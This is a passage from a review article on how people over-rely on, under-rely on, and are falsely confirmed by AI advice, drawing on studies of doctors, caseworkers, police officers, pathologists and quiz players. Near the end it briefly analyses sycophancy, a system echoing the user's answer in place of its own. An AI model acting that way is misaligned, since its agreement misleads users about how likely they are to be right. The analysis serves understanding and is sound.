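In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the right answer was 0. The labels explain the difference between the two ratings but probably not why both were so high, since people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway.

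Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors' decisions may have been reasonable. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think that the system was untested. This defence is stronger for their treatment of the first few patients than for their ratings after 60 patients, when they had seen evidence that the labels were useless.

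It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the advice coming from AI. In an earlier version of the experiment, lay people followed similar labels that the researchers hadn't attributed to AI. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was right for half of the faces. Some participants believed the guidance came from an AI system, and others believed it came from people. On average, answers matched the wrong guidance on 17.9 of 40 faces when it supposedly came from AI and on 16.7 when it supposedly came from people. Overall, the source made no significant difference to how often answers matched the guidance.

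Those figures also overstate how often the guidance misled people. In earlier research, people working alone were right about 67% of the time on such faces, so their answers would have matched the wrong guidance on about 13 faces in 40 even if they hadn't seen it. The guidance changed only about five answers in 40. This effect may be so much smaller than the one for film trivia because people can look at faces and judge for themselves.

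### Rejecting advice that is right

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people often give too little weight to advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, when moving halfway would have made them more accurate. People also stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, a related failure that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named "algorithm aversion" in 2015. This is an error if they then switch to something worse, for example if they abandon a program that is wrong 10% of the time for their own forecasts, which are wrong 30% of the time.

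Other researchers have since found that people often prefer algorithms to human judgment in structured tasks, and called this "algorithm appreciation". The two findings are compatible, since people may expect a lot from an algorithm and so be more disappointed when it fails.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) studied how people use a lie detector. The 373 participants read accounts of events such as car accidents. The people who wrote the accounts might have lied to get more money from an insurer. Each account came with a verdict and a confidence score from an invented AI system. Participants believed the system was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and the verdicts they saw were in fact right about that often.

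People rightly followed the more accurate system more closely. But they departed further from its verdicts when it was more confident, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. Their adjustments either made the verdicts less accurate or didn't help. Earlier research found that lay people detect lies no better than chance without special methods, so participants had little basis for overruling a system that was right 89% of the time. If someone overruled it on a random fifth of the statements, their accuracy would fall to about 73% (0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 11%). Doing the same with the weaker system would lower accuracy by only about 2 points.

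The scale participants used may explain part of the result. Someone who always answers near the middle will be further from an extreme verdict than from a cautious one, whatever she thinks of the system. But the scale wouldn't explain why people resisted accusations in particular. Loconte and colleagues suggest that they did so partly because people overestimate their ability to detect lies, but also because they normally assume others are honest and accusing someone has bad social consequences.

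The last two reasons are good ones outside the experiment. Half of the experiment's statements were deceptive, but suppose that only one in ten were, and that the system was right 89% of the time about both lies and truths. Out of 1,000 statements, it would correctly accuse 89 liars and wrongly accuse 99 honest people, so most of its accusations would be false. Even with equal numbers of lies and truths, someone who thought a false accusation was nine times as bad as a missed lie should accept an accusation only if it were at least 90% likely to be true, and this system's accusations would be 89% likely to be true. Some of the participants who rejected right advice may therefore have been applying a rule that works well in ordinary life.

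*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined real decisions in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. These teams were supposed to discuss the report first, then look at the score, and then make a final decision. The researchers analysed transcripts of meetings covering 207 reports.

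The scores had no significant relationship to the decisions, and a high score changed a team's mind in only two cases. When a score agreed with a decision, the caseworkers accepted it without criticism. They found middling scores useless, and one called a score of 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score conflicted with their decision, they usually looked for faults in the score, arguing that it relied too much on a family's history, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, or missed the context.

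Some of these arguments were sound. The score didn't use the content of the current report, so it couldn't reflect a recent injury or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. Others rested on a misunderstanding. Caseworkers expected the parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool didn't use them. A few admitted they hadn't read the training material, and nobody discussed the percentages shown beside the scores, from which they could have learned what a score of 12 meant.

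This is clear evidence that the caseworkers discounted the scores, but not that they were wrong to do so, because Eiermann and colleagues didn't compare the decisions with what later happened to the children. A child with the highest score had a 35% chance of removal within two years, so about two in three such children would stay at home. The score also predicts removal, whereas the team had to decide whether this particular report needed an investigation. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field trial with hundreds of child protection workers, human oversight of an algorithm made decisions more efficient and fairer. Some of the apparent under-reliance may therefore be workers using information that the algorithm doesn't have.

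### What moves people from one failure to the other?

The same person may follow a chatbot's advice about films and ignore a risk score at work. One likely reason is that she had already formed a view before she saw the score. The caseworkers had discussed each report before they saw the score, and most of them defended their decision. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw the AI label before they decided. The quiz players in Gor and colleagues' study nearly always accepted an AI answer when they had no firm answer of their own. These studies differ in many other ways, but they fit Schemmer and colleagues' suspicion that committing to an answer anchors people to it.

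Experience has a similar effect. It made the radiologists better at resisting wrong suggestions. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched an algorithm's risk scores more closely than did the decisions of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. Senior staff may also reject more correct advice, so these findings don't show that they rely on AI more appropriately. Experiments in which the advice is always wrong can't measure how often people reject correct advice.

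*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people also defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. The woman with the fever can check whether a chatbot has added up her doses of paracetamol correctly, but not whether her symptoms suggest dengue, so she is more likely to defer to it about dengue, where she is less able to catch an error. This can still be sensible, because the chatbot is often more likely than she is to be right about things she can't check.

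People also seem to give more weight to advice that steers them away from the mistake they fear most. The participants with the lie detector were reluctant to accuse anyone, and they resisted "lying" results more than "honest" ones. The caseworkers had to worry about leaving a child in danger, and in both cases where a score changed their decision, a high score led them to act. Designers of advice systems can't assume that people will treat a "yes" and a "no" alike.

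People's attitudes to AI predict their response to its advice less consistently. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Pearson and colleagues found that people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when they had AI guidance. But in Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither doctors' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was predicted how often they gave the drug.

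Time pressure had little effect on how often people followed wrong AI advice in Shaw and Nave's second experiment. Some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Their accuracy when working alone was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. But they didn't consult the chatbot more often, and when it was wrong they followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6%. Time pressure mostly made them worse at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. In the combined data, people under time pressure who had consulted a wrong chatbot rejected its answer about a fifth of the time, but got the puzzle right only 6.2% of the time.

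Under time pressure, participants who used the chatbot on at least two puzzles solved 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People working alone without a time limit solved far fewer than 71.3%.

In the third experiment, 450 people took part, and some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This made them more selective. They rejected wrong answers from the chatbot 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%, and followed right ones slightly more often than before. Their accuracy improved in every condition:

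| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

But wrong advice still lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the paid group and about 12 in the unpaid group, compared with working alone. The paid group's accuracy may have dropped more because it was higher to begin with. However, the figures for working alone are less precise, since each person did only one puzzle that way.

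Payment had a different effect in the film experiments, where participants got no feedback. With payment, participants in the experiment with reminders asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. Because nearly all the advice was wrong, any increase in caution would have improved their scores. If the advice had been right, the same caution would have been under-reliance. So it is unclear whether payment alone makes people better at telling good advice from bad, or only warier of all advice. Unlike the film questions, the puzzles let people check an answer by thinking harder, and people soon found out whether they had been right. These experiments don't show which of these advantages helps most, because Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback.

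### From the laboratory to everyday use

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately made the advice wrong far more often than a good system's would be. This is a sensible way to measure how people respond to errors, but it doesn't measure how much harm AI advice does in everyday use. That also depends on how often people encounter errors, whether they would have been right without the advice, and what is at stake.

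Shaw and Nave's own figures show how different the two can be. In their first experiment, people solved 45.8% of the puzzles alone, 71.0% with a right chatbot and 31.5% with a wrong one. If the chatbot is right with probability p, people with access to it can expect to do better than those without it when

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) > 45.8

which is true when p is above about 36%. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so its users solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, a little more than people working alone. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have solved 69%. The threshold is this low because people are bad at these puzzles. Someone who can solve 90% of them alone would be foolish to rely on a chatbot that is right half the time.

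Shaw and Nave concede that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. Following wrong advice therefore doesn't show that someone was unreasonable unless she also ignored evidence she had, such as the recoveries that the doctors saw or the readings on a pilot's other instruments. In most experiments with planted errors, participants have no such evidence beyond what they happen to know about the subject.

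As a system improves, rejecting its right advice can come to cause more errors than following its wrong advice. Suppose a user asks a chatbot 1,000 questions. She would answer 60% of them correctly on her own, and the chatbot is right 95% of the time, independently of her. She switches to the chatbot's answer in 60% of the cases where she was right and it is wrong, and rejects its answer in 10% of the cases where she was wrong and it is right. She would then make 38 errors by rejecting right advice and 18 by following wrong advice, even though she follows wrong advice at a much higher rate.

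| | Opportunities | Rate | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 50 × 0.6 = 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Under-reliance | 950 × 0.4 = 380 | 10% | 38 |

She loses about twice as many right answers by occasionally rejecting the chatbot's correct advice (38) as by following its wrong advice (18). Following wrong advice could still do more harm overall if the chatbot's rare errors were much more harmful than her own, and she may care about some of those 18 answers far more than all of the other 38.

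The experiments may also understate how often people follow wrong advice from a system that is usually right. People tend to check automated aids less as they come to trust them, so a doctor who has seen 500 correct suggestions may look less carefully at the next one than a study participant who has seen ten. Participants also know they are being tested and may expect a trick. On the other hand, they often have no second source, no colleague to ask and little reason to care about the answer. The net effect of these differences is unclear.

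Tests with advice that researchers haven't altered are closer to ordinary use. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, doctors used written scan reports to classify deposits in neck arteries, with and without help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. Among 800 readings by junior doctors, 33 were right without the model but wrong with it. Their most common error, putting the most advanced type of deposit in a lower category, fell from 88 cases without the model to 21 with it, a drop about twice as large as the number of readings that went from right to wrong. Those 33 readings are 4.1% of the total, which can't be compared directly with the 80% in the puzzle experiment because it is a share of all readings, not of the cases in which the model was wrong.

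Errors of commission also affect patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% the error led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Clinicians accepted these errors much less often than people followed the chatbot's wrong advice about the puzzles, perhaps because clinicians can read an electrocardiogram themselves. But when they did accept an error, the consequences fell on patients, who had probably never seen the recording.

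## Why do people trust an AI system that agrees with them?

People tend to trust an AI system more after it has agreed with them. The woman with the fever may already be fairly sure that she has flu. If the chatbot also says flu, she will probably feel surer, and she may trust it more next time. If she has dengue, this is a false confirmation, in which an AI judgment reinforces a wrong human judgment by being wrong in the same way.

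A person doesn't change her mind when an AI system agrees with her, so researchers who study agreement measure trust and confidence as well as final answers. They also compare how people respond to advice that matches their view and advice that doesn't.

### When advice matches a professional's judgment

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) describes an experiment in which 124 Dutch police officers decided where to go after a crime, with help from an invented AI system. Each officer read up to three short reports, of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, a map showed two places where the officer could help close off the area, and the system recommended one. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place they would choose from experience. For example, cash-machine robbers nearly always escape by motorway.

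On a seven-point scale, officers' trust in the AI recommendation averaged about 5.25 when it matched their professional judgment and about 4.9 when it didn't. Adding a short explanation made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

Officers' average trust was above the middle of the scale whether or not a recommendation confirmed what they already thought, and the two averages differed by only 0.4 points. The researchers' conclusion that officers only trust recommendations that confirm their views is therefore too strong. It is also unclear whether the officers were biased. If robbers nearly always take the motorway, a system that sends the police somewhere else has probably made a mistake, and an officer who knows this should trust it less.

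Bashkirova and Krpan found a similar pattern among psychologists in 2024. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), the psychologists favoured AI recommendations that matched their own judgment, and those who rated their expertise highly were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't. This, too, is how a real expert should behave, so researchers need cases in which the professional was wrong to begin with to find out whether agreement does harm.

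Rosbach and colleagues looked for such cases among 28 pathology experts, most of them with at least 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in images of stained tissue were tumour cells. Pathologists make such estimates routinely and often disagree. A mistake can matter because a molecular test on a sample with too few tumour cells may wrongly come back negative. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an estimate from a real AI system. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown put them under time pressure.

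The researchers first examined cases in which the expert's original estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate were all too high or all too low. In these cases, experts' final estimates were closer to the AI's when its error was closer to their original one. For every extra percentage point between the AI's estimate and the expert's original estimate, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's.

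An expert with no preference for agreement would produce this same result, even though it looks like false confirmation. Suppose she always moves 39% of the way from her own estimate towards the AI's, so that 61% of the original gap remains. If she said 30% and the AI says 40%, she ends up at 33.9%, which is 6.1 points from the AI. If the AI says 60%, she ends up at 41.7%, which is 18.3 points away.

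Rosbach and colleagues compared how much weight experts gave to their own estimates and to the AI's. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of an expert's wrong estimate, it had a weight of 0.60 in the expert's final answer, while the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the AI's estimate was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to theirs, at 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

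This is better evidence that agreement increases the influence of wrong advice, but the two sets of cases aren't fully comparable. The researchers kept a close case only if the three estimates were all too high or all too low, and they didn't apply this condition to the distant cases. The condition removes some cases in which an expert moved away from the AI's figure, so it may exaggerate the difference. Images also vary in difficulty, and experts may be more confident about images that are easy for both them and the AI to read.

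The researchers concluded that time pressure had weakened confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They had expected the opposite. The figure of 0.61 was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. But this figure also falls if experts move further towards the AI whatever its output, and they did. Their average reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The researchers suggest that automation bias may have overshadowed confirmation bias when the experts were in a hurry.

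The term "false confirmation" comes from Rosenbacke, who studied doctors assessing the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI system. Almost none of the doctors revised a wrong diagnosis after the system had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. But false confirmation only adds an error if the person would otherwise have caught the mistake, and these doctors had made their errors before they saw the advice and might well have kept most of them without it.

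### A wrong answer with one AI teammate behind it

The quiz players in Gor and colleagues' tournament often had a good chance to catch their mistakes, because each team had two AI teammates and one might give the right answer when the other didn't. On questions where players could review the AIs' suggestions, they first agreed on their own answer. One team was asked to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table and said nitrogen. One AI teammate agreed, while the other said carbon with 93% confidence. The team kept nitrogen and scored.

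The players made 1,440 such decisions in 24 games. Their own answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time, so most of the advice helped them. In 998 cases, the players had a wrong answer or no answer, and at least one AI teammate offered the right one. They failed to adopt it in 39 of these cases (3.9%).

In 31 of the 998 cases, one AI teammate gave the same wrong answer as the players while the other gave the right one. The players missed the right answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%), compared with 2.0% of the other 967. The 31 cases were 3% of the total but accounted for about half of the right answers the players missed.

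This comparison makes the effect look larger than it is. In most of the 967 cases the players had no answer or were unsure of it, and they had little reason to resist a suggestion. It is fairer to compare cases in which they were equally confident:

| Players' first answer | One AI teammate gave the same wrong answer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Missed 17 of 21 (81.0%) | Missed 13 of 157 (8.3%) |
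| Unsure or no answer | Missed 3 of 10 (30.0%) | Missed 6 of 810 (0.7%) |

The gap is still very large. With only 31 cases, the 64.5% rate has a standard margin of error running from about 47% to 79%, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The cause is harder to establish. Gor and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, but acknowledge that they observed games without controlling which answers the AI teammates gave. A wrong answer that both experienced players and an AI system give is probably tempting, so the players might have kept it even without the AI's agreement. They may also have followed the majority. When two of the three answers in front of them were the same wrong one, this would have led them to keep it without favouring their own opinion.

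The same habit also helped players keep right answers. When at least one AI teammate backed a right answer, players abandoned it only 0.5% of the time, far less often than when neither did. Players could also reject a wrong answer that an AI had confirmed. In one game, an AI teammate called Magicarp gave the players' own answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. After the players read both explanations, one said they trusted the second system's citation more because it referred to the actual text of the question. The players switched to the second system's answer, which was right.

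### Is it a bias to keep a confirmed answer?

An experimenter can test what agreement causes by deciding at random whether the advice will agree with the participant. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) did this with 81 people, most of them under 35. Participants read eight descriptions of symptoms. For each, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a recorded recommendation from a supposed AI symptom checker, and chose again. The recommendation agreed with their first choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four, whatever that choice was.

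| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 4 of 324 (1.2%) | 148 of 324 (45.7%) |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time for final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The first row is weak evidence of bias, because people have no new reason to change an answer that a source has just endorsed. The four cases in which someone did are harder to explain than the 320 in which nobody did. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also didn't score the diagnoses for correctness, so their results can't show whether people were wrong to keep an answer or to change it. They agree that simple deference to the AI could explain how often people revised their answers.

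The researchers base their case for confirmation bias mainly on the second row. Participants became much more confident when the system agreed with them, but hardly less confident when it disagreed. The researchers argue that someone who gave equal weight to both kinds of advice would have lost about as much confidence from disagreement as she gained from agreement.

That isn't so, because a person who hears a contradiction can change her answer. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient has flu, a 25% chance of a cold and a 25% chance of dengue. She believes that the system names the right illness 70% of the time and each of the wrong ones 15% of the time. If it says flu, the probability of flu becomes

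(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.15) = 82%

If it says dengue, the probability of dengue becomes

(0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.15) = 61%

So she should switch to dengue and be more confident in it than she was in flu. Her confidence rises by 32 points when the system agrees and by 11 when it disagrees, although she treats both answers the same way.

Something like this happened in the experiment. The small average drop of 0.09 combines 148 cases in which people switched and became 0.24 points more confident with 176 in which they kept their answer and became 0.36 points less confident. The 0.36-point drop is smaller than the gain from agreement, but we would expect a smaller drop than average in these cases because the contradiction had failed to persuade people. The experiment shows that agreement makes people surer and quicker, but not that they became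 surer than they should have been.

### Judging an adviser without an answer key

If the woman with the fever recovers in a week, she may never find out whether she had flu. She can't judge the chatbot by how often it is right, but she knows how often it agrees with her. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) investigated whether people judge advisers by how often they agree with them. The advisers in the experiments were imaginary people, each with a photograph and a recorded voice, rather than AI systems.

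Each participant saw two boxes of dots on a screen for 160 milliseconds. She said which box had more dots and how sure she was, heard an adviser's opinion, and could then revise her answer. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 70% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback after individual answers. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and measured influence by how much a participant's confidence shifted after she heard the adviser's opinion.

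Agreement can reveal who is accurate, provided that people judge independently. If the participant is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of trials, and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. She can tell which adviser is better by counting how often each agrees with her, although she will underestimate both if she treats the agreement rate as their accuracy.

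She can do better by considering how sure she was. If she is 80% sure of her answer and the adviser disagrees, the adviser has a 20% chance of being right. If she is 55% sure, the adviser's chance is 45%, so the disagreement should count against the adviser much less. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. They compared people's behaviour with three simple models of how trust might develop. The Accuracy model learned from feedback about who was right, the Consensus model counted agreements, and the Confidence model weighted each agreement by how sure the participant had been.

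In the first experiment, with 46 people, the four advisers judged independently of the participants. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. They also differed in calibration. Two were always right when they said they were sure, while the other two's confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. Participants trusted the accurate advisers and the well-calibrated ones more, and feedback made no significant difference. People apparently learned who was reliable even without being told the right answers. All three also predicted more trust in the better advisers, so this experiment couldn't distinguish between the models.

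The second experiment, with another 46 people, broke the link between agreement and accuracy. The computer made each adviser's opinion depend on whether the participant's first answer was right. Out of every ten trials, a participant would typically get seven right and three wrong, and the advisers behaved like this on average:

| Adviser | Agreed when participant was right | Agreed when participant was wrong | Agreement | Accuracy |
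|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agreed | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agreed less | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, often agreed | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agreed less | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 60% | 60% |

The third adviser is the dangerous one because she makes the same mistakes as the participant. She agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong (83%) than when the participant was right (79%), so her agreement should have made people a little less confident.

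When participants received feedback, their trust depended mostly on advisers' accuracy. Without feedback, their trust ratings depended on how often advisers agreed with them and showed no effect of accuracy. Accurate advisers still influenced people's answers somewhat more than less accurate ones did, but agreement had a larger effect. The Confidence model could also partly identify the accurate advisers, because people are usually surer when they are right, and accurate advisers agreed with them more often in those cases. The Consensus model could barely identify them.

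In the third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, all three advisers were right about 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often, but they differed in when they agreed. When participants had answered correctly, a "bias-sharing" adviser agreed 80% of the time if the participant was confident and 60% if the participant was unsure. An "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and an unbiased one agreed 70% of the time either way. Without feedback, people trusted the bias-sharing adviser most, as the Confidence model predicted, though the difference from the anti-bias adviser was not statistically significant. Contrary to the model's other prediction, they did not trust the anti-bias adviser least. With feedback, people trusted the anti-bias adviser most, perhaps because support is most useful to people who are right but doubt themselves.

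Across the three experiments, the Confidence model matched the final confidence of people who received no feedback better than the Consensus model did. It describes the main pattern well but leaves some results unexplained.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge AI systems this way too. Participants recruited online used 22 pieces of information, such as the two people's ages and how attractive one had found the other, to predict whether someone who had been on a speed date would want to see the other person again. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their own.

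In the first experiment, everyone judged the same 30 dates. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20, though they weren't always correct. On these, the model agreed with the majority's answer 40%, 70% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. Nobody learned how accurate it was. More agreement on the first 20 dates made people more willing to follow the model on the last ten. This is what we would expect if people used agreement to form an opinion of the model and then applied that opinion to new cases.

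The second experiment was the same, except that after the first 20 dates the participants learned what share the model had got right, which was either 50% or 80%. Their reliance on the model then depended mostly on this figure, and no longer on how often it had agreed with them.

In the third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how confident people were when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed with it. Disagreeing on a case they felt sure about made people rely on the model less, but only if they had mostly agreed with it on other cases they felt sure about. If they had mostly agreed on cases where they were unsure, the disagreement made no difference. Perhaps people didn't trust the model much to begin with when it had only matched their guesses.

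These habits could have larger effects when people choose whom to consult. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated two groups of agents with opposite biases who used agreement to learn whom to trust. When feedback followed every decision, both groups lost their biases. When agents preferred to consult those they trusted, small biases could persist even if feedback followed 80% of decisions. When feedback was rare, these agents mostly consulted others who shared their bias, and in some simulations each group became more extreme. A user who tries several chatbots and keeps the one that seems most sensible may be making a similar choice, especially if that chatbot would agree with whatever she said.

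### Inference, motivated reasoning or reassurance?

According to this explanation, people use agreement, perhaps mistakenly, to judge whether a source is reliable. Two other explanations don't involve judging the source. In motivated reasoning, people accept whatever supports a conclusion they want to be true. In social validation, people find it reassuring that someone else thinks as they do, even if they learn nothing new about that person. The woman who hears "flu" might conclude that the chatbot knows medicine, feel relieved because she was afraid of dengue, or feel less alone in her opinion.

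The dot experiments count against motivated reasoning as a complete explanation. Hardly anyone cares which of two boxes has more dots, although participants may still have wanted to believe that they were good at the task. Lu and Yin's second experiment is stronger evidence that people use agreement to judge how accurate a model is, because they largely stopped using it once they learned the model's actual accuracy. That information shouldn't have made so much difference if they had trusted the model because they liked hearing their own opinion repeated.

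Rosbach and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people agreed more with an AI system that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate system whose errors were unlike a person's. A system that makes the same mistakes as its users will agree with them more often, so people who judge it by agreement will overrate it. They would also underrate a system that makes strange errors.

But inference doesn't explain everything. In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, people who received feedback had better evidence than agreement, yet they still trusted advisers who agreed with them more than equally accurate advisers who didn't. The researchers suggest that these participants gave more weight to trials on which the adviser agreed than to trials on which the adviser disagreed. This may be confirmation bias, or a useful habit that people keep after they no longer need it.

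Motivated reasoning is easier to see when people have a decision to defend. The child welfare workers in Colorado accepted risk scores that agreed with their decisions and looked for faults in those that didn't. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study of decisions about whether to admit cancer patients with Covid-19 to hospital. Participants used an AI system's explanations to justify what they had already decided, but didn't change their minds when the explanations contradicted them. Neither case proves motivated reasoning, since it can be sensible to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. The extra checking becomes unreasonable when someone would have accepted the same argument if it had supported her.

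Research on how people take advice about numbers provides some evidence for social validation. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite studies in which advice close to people's own estimates made them more confident but barely changed those estimates. The agreement could have reassured them, but people who treated the adviser as an independent second opinion would also become more confident without changing their answers.

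Their own experiment tested this better by playing participants half of the recommendations in a human-like voice, with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, mechanical one. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy. If people wanted others to share their opinions, agreement from the human-like voice should have reassured them more, but the gap in confidence between agreement and disagreement was almost the same for both voices (0.99 and 1.03 points). This is only modest evidence against social validation, because participants thought both voices sounded fairly artificial.

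Other results suggest that people don't always prefer advice that agrees with them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands on selective adherence, their term for following advice when it fits a stereotype about a group and disregarding it when it doesn't. Selten and colleagues cite this work in support of their own findings, but its results were mixed. Selective adherence appeared in one experiment, where it was no stronger for an algorithm's advice than for a human expert's. It didn't appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

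The quiz players also learned to judge their AI teammates by results. They began the tournament knowing nothing about the 16 systems, which had uninformative nicknames. At the in-person event, the order in which teams drafted the systems came to match how well the systems performed, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.57 online, which was not statistically significant with only eight systems. When their two AI teammates disagreed and one was right, players went from picking the right one 27% of the time to 75% over the rounds. Unlike most chatbot users, they could see which systems had answered correctly before they chose again.

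## When is agreement evidence that an answer is right?

Agreement is evidence only if the system would have been less likely to agree with a user who was wrong. Suppose the woman with the fever thinks she has flu, and the chatbot agrees. She has learned nothing if it would have agreed whatever illness she had, but she has good reason to be more confident if it would probably have contradicted her if she had dengue.

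A yes-or-no question lets us put numbers on this. Suppose a user answers 70% of such questions correctly, a system answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56% of questions (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 6% (0.3 × 0.2), so they agree on 62%. The probability that a shared answer is right is

0.56 / 0.62 = 90%

Now suppose that half the time, the system ignores its own answer and repeats the user's. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the same kind of model, in which a reply is either the system's own view or a repetition of the user's.

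| | Never echoes | Echoes half the time | Always echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 63% | 70% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 18% | 30% |
| Only the user right | 14% | 7% | 0% |
| Only the system right | 24% | 12% | 0% |
| Chance that a shared answer is right | 56/62 = 90% | 63/81 = 78% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Chance that the user is right when they disagree | 14/38 = 37% | 7/19 = 37% | they never disagree |

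If a system always echoes the user, its agreement doesn't change how likely she is to be right. If it echoes her half the time, it disagrees half as often as it would without echoing, but each disagreement is just as strong evidence, because the system can only disagree when it isn't echoing. A user should therefore take a contradiction from a flatterer as seriously as one from an independent adviser, and more seriously if the flatterer echoes her except when it has strong grounds to object.

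When a question has more than two possible answers, agreement can be stronger evidence, because two sources that are both wrong may give different answers. With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the independent system and the user would share a wrong answer on only 2% of questions, and a shared answer would be right 97% of the time. But errors are rarely spread evenly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when AI models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If the user and the system chose the same wrong option that often when both were wrong, a shared answer would be right 91% of the time.

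### Judging a system by how often it agrees

People who never learn the right answers tend to judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. If h is the user's accuracy and a is the system's, we can rearrange the earlier formula for independent errors, ha + (1 − h)(1 − a), as

agreement rate = (1 − h) + (2h − 1)a

The factor 2h − 1 determines how much a system's accuracy affects its agreement with her. If she is right 90% of the time, the factor is 0.8, so a system that is 10 points more accurate will agree with her 8 points more often. If she is right half the time, the factor is zero, and every system agrees with her on half of the questions. Below that, it is negative:

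| User's accuracy | Agreement with a 60% accurate system | Agreement with a 90% accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 82% |
| 70% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | 34% |

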